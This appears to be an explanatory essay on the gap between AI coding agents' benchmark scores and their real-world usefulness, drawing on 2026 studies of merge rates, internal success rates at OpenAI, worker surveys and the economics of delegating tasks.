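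Some criteria cover blockers, which are faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. In one task, the agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output is the same, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

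A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and draws on 55% more repositories than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the earlier version. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published with the model, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

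The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have cleared every blocker, and the real share is probably higher. If 60% cleared them and met 82% of the weighted criteria on average, the score would be about 49%. By Cognition's criteria, the best agents now produce mergeable code about half the time or more, on larger changes than those in METR's March study. That is much higher than none out of 15, although the tasks and agents differ too much for a direct comparison. No maintainer reviews the individual submissions, so the result also depends on how well the criteria and the language model match a maintainer's judgment.

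### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so working code fails. Other tasks have instructions that are misleading or leave out a requirement, and some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Overly strict tests don't seem to have affected METR's March study much. When maintainers reviewed 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

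### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Outside these studies, projects merge most of the pull requests that agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them and found a merge rate of 71%, ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 38% had received no meaningful human review and 23% duplicated other work, while only 3% had an incorrect implementation. Merge rates depend heavily on the project, the submitter and the kind of change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster, and found that acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers re-ran, only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed how the program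 behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. A merge therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is good, but agents' merged code isn't necessarily worse than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that in popular Python projects it introduced bugs about as often as human code, or less often.

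## Workplace records, surveys and attempts to explain the gap

AI companies give agents a lot of their own research work, and some now publish how often the agents finish it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures. They cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, and a task counts as a success only if nobody had to step in.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
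|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% when writing code for running and serving models.

### What OpenAI counts as a success

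METR times people for its benchmark, but nobody did so for these tasks. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and the length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The September results leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could bias the success rate in either direction. They also show that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two reports may not be directly comparable.

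OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the total, the rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents haven't improved at either. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

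People may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual OpenAI Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for changes in what people delegate, since some three-hour tasks are much easier for agents than others. Still, the success rate doubled in one length band and nearly tripled in the other, and only a drastic change in delegation could explain all of that increase.

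### Naam's factor of 33

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks badly overstate the length of tasks agents can handle at work. He compares 80% horizons, using workplace figures from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
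|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark scores of the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Naam calculates the benchmark figures by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into an estimated METR horizon. For the best models on 1 September, this gives 26.7 hours. Dividing by 133 puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes, and dividing by 177 puts Google's at about nine. If the ratio of 33 uses the same 12 minutes, the benchmark horizon for OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours.

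The conversion is an extrapolation, because it assumes that the newest models will show the same relationship between index score and horizon as earlier ones. The 80% horizon at work is also hard to pin down. OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two hours or more, so the 80% point lies far below those bands. Fitting METR's curve to the two bands, with the geometric mean of each band's limits as its length, gives rough horizons:

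| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it depends heavily on the slope of the curve. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 and the same 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, the horizon would be 28 minutes, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 14.

Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The fitted figures also show slow growth at 80%, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not so far from the 3.6 months reported for METR's benchmark. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones, though two bands are weak evidence for either trend.

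One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may be the wrong index. His comparison with *AI 2027* avoids the index, but that scenario was a forecast, so a large gap in that comparison is not evidence against METR's measurements. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the relevant ones for judging benchmarks, and they do depend on the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This is hard to check because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. There is some evidence against a large lead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,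 Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group behind the index. None of them, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 58% and 44% of the rest, and the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. The benchmark figure of 6.6 hours would then be nine times the fitted one. Thomas Kwa described the same problem with METR's own tasks in his January note for METR (2026), where he pointed out that if broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

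Naam is probably right that agents' horizons at work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, but the factor of 33 is too fragile to rely on. The gap looks smaller at 50% success. The 80% horizons in METR's original paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI.

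### What workers report

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, asked how much faster people complete their tasks with AI (speed) and how much more their work is worth to them, their team or their managers (value). The two can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks quick enough to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even though the project may hardly need one.

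The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, equivalent to a 67% reduction in task time. METR also asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

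METR has several reasons to think these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

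The survey's figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 is based on respondents' memories of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right because the people and tasks were different, but the survey can't confirm this.

### Estimates from agents' transcripts

Records of people's sessions with agents avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. In February, METR (2026) published an analysis by Amy Deng of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. It counted failed and abandoned work as zero time.

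Deng then estimated how long the staff had spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which a person had typed at least one message. She counted a window only once, even if the person was using several agents. The time saving was the ratio of the two estimates, and it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

Deng treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In one sample of eight pull requests, three and a half were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. The language model also gave longer times than people did for most of the 34 transcripts she used to check it, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three. The windows may add to the overestimate, since someone who reads an agent's code for 20 minutes without typing may appear to have spent no time on it.

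A speedup on some tasks also gives a smaller speedup over the whole day. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The day's output is then 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work, or 2.5 times the usual amount.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days they contributed, they produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Few people could do that much in a day without AI, so the rise is decent evidence that AI increased their output. Epoch considers its figures an upper bound, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

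Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied more than a doubling of a researcher's total output. The calculation depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful given how agents' code fares in review. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Tasks that need judgment

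METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 found that horizons are still rising exponentially on tasks a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues also gave models AI research tasks whose results are harder to judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

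Training methods may explain part of the gap. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is poorly defined and may take months to become clear.

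OpenAI's researchers also criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop" in interviews for the company's November report, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents' research judgment may therefore be improving.

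### Missing quality and missing context

Tests miss some of the work, which explains part of the gap. The evidence for this is strong and direct. In METR's March study, the newest model's time horizon was about six times shorter when measured by maintainers' decisions instead of tests. Someone still has to do the missing work, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

Agents also lack context that maintainers have, which fits the first trial's finding that AI slowed developers most on familiar work. Differences in context may also inflate Naam's ratio of 33. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take outsiders, who needed at least five times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at one hour could take five hours on METR's scale, which would reduce the ratio to about seven. The size of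 this correction is very uncertain.

### When it pays to delegate

A 50% success rate is often too low to be useful, because a person has to check every result and redo the failures. In METR's August 2025 study, the issues took maintainers 78 minutes on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, and a passing submission needed about 26 minutes of repair.

Suppose a maintainer gives every issue to the agent, repairs the successes and redoes the failures from scratch. If p is the success rate and c is the time in minutes spent on prompting, waiting and review, the average time per issue is

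c + 26p + 78(1 − p)

This is less than 78 minutes only if

c < 52p

With p = 0.38, delegation breaks even when prompting, waiting and review take about 20 minutes. A higher success rate allows more time for them:

| Success rate | Break-even time for prompting, waiting and review | Change in task time if they take 30 min |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 20 min | +13% |
| 60% | 31 min | −2% |
| 80% | 42 min | −15% |
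| 95% | 49 min | −25% |

The calculation assumes that every issue is average, that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping, that review always reveals whether an attempt succeeded, and that the maintainer does nothing else while waiting. The success rate had a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the first break-even time could be anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes. Even an agent that always passed the tests would save at most 52 of the 78 minutes unless its code also needed less fixing.

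Some jobs need more than 95% reliability, which METR can't easily measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### People, agents and newer tools

Time horizons also leave out the time a person spends using the agent, which the trials measured. In the calculation above, including that time can turn a speedup into a slowdown. If prompting, waiting and review take 35 minutes, tasks take about 20% longer at a 38% success rate, close to the 19% increase in METR's first trial. The match is partly coincidence, because developers in that trial could choose when to use AI and mostly worked alongside it.

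Running several agents at once could reduce the time people lose to waiting. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI. In Deng's analysis of seven people, the person with the largest time saving averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between one and 1.5. The sample is too small to show that the extra agents caused the saving, and some of the extra work may have been of little value. But developers in METR's trials worked on one issue at a time, so Deng thinks the trials may have understated what AI can do.

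The tools of early 2025 are also out of date. METR's later trial pointed towards a time saving, and selection probably made that saving look smaller than it was. Given this result and OpenAI's records, many developers who were slower with AI in early 2025 would probably be faster with it now. But newer tools can't explain the gap that remained in late 2026, when OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them.
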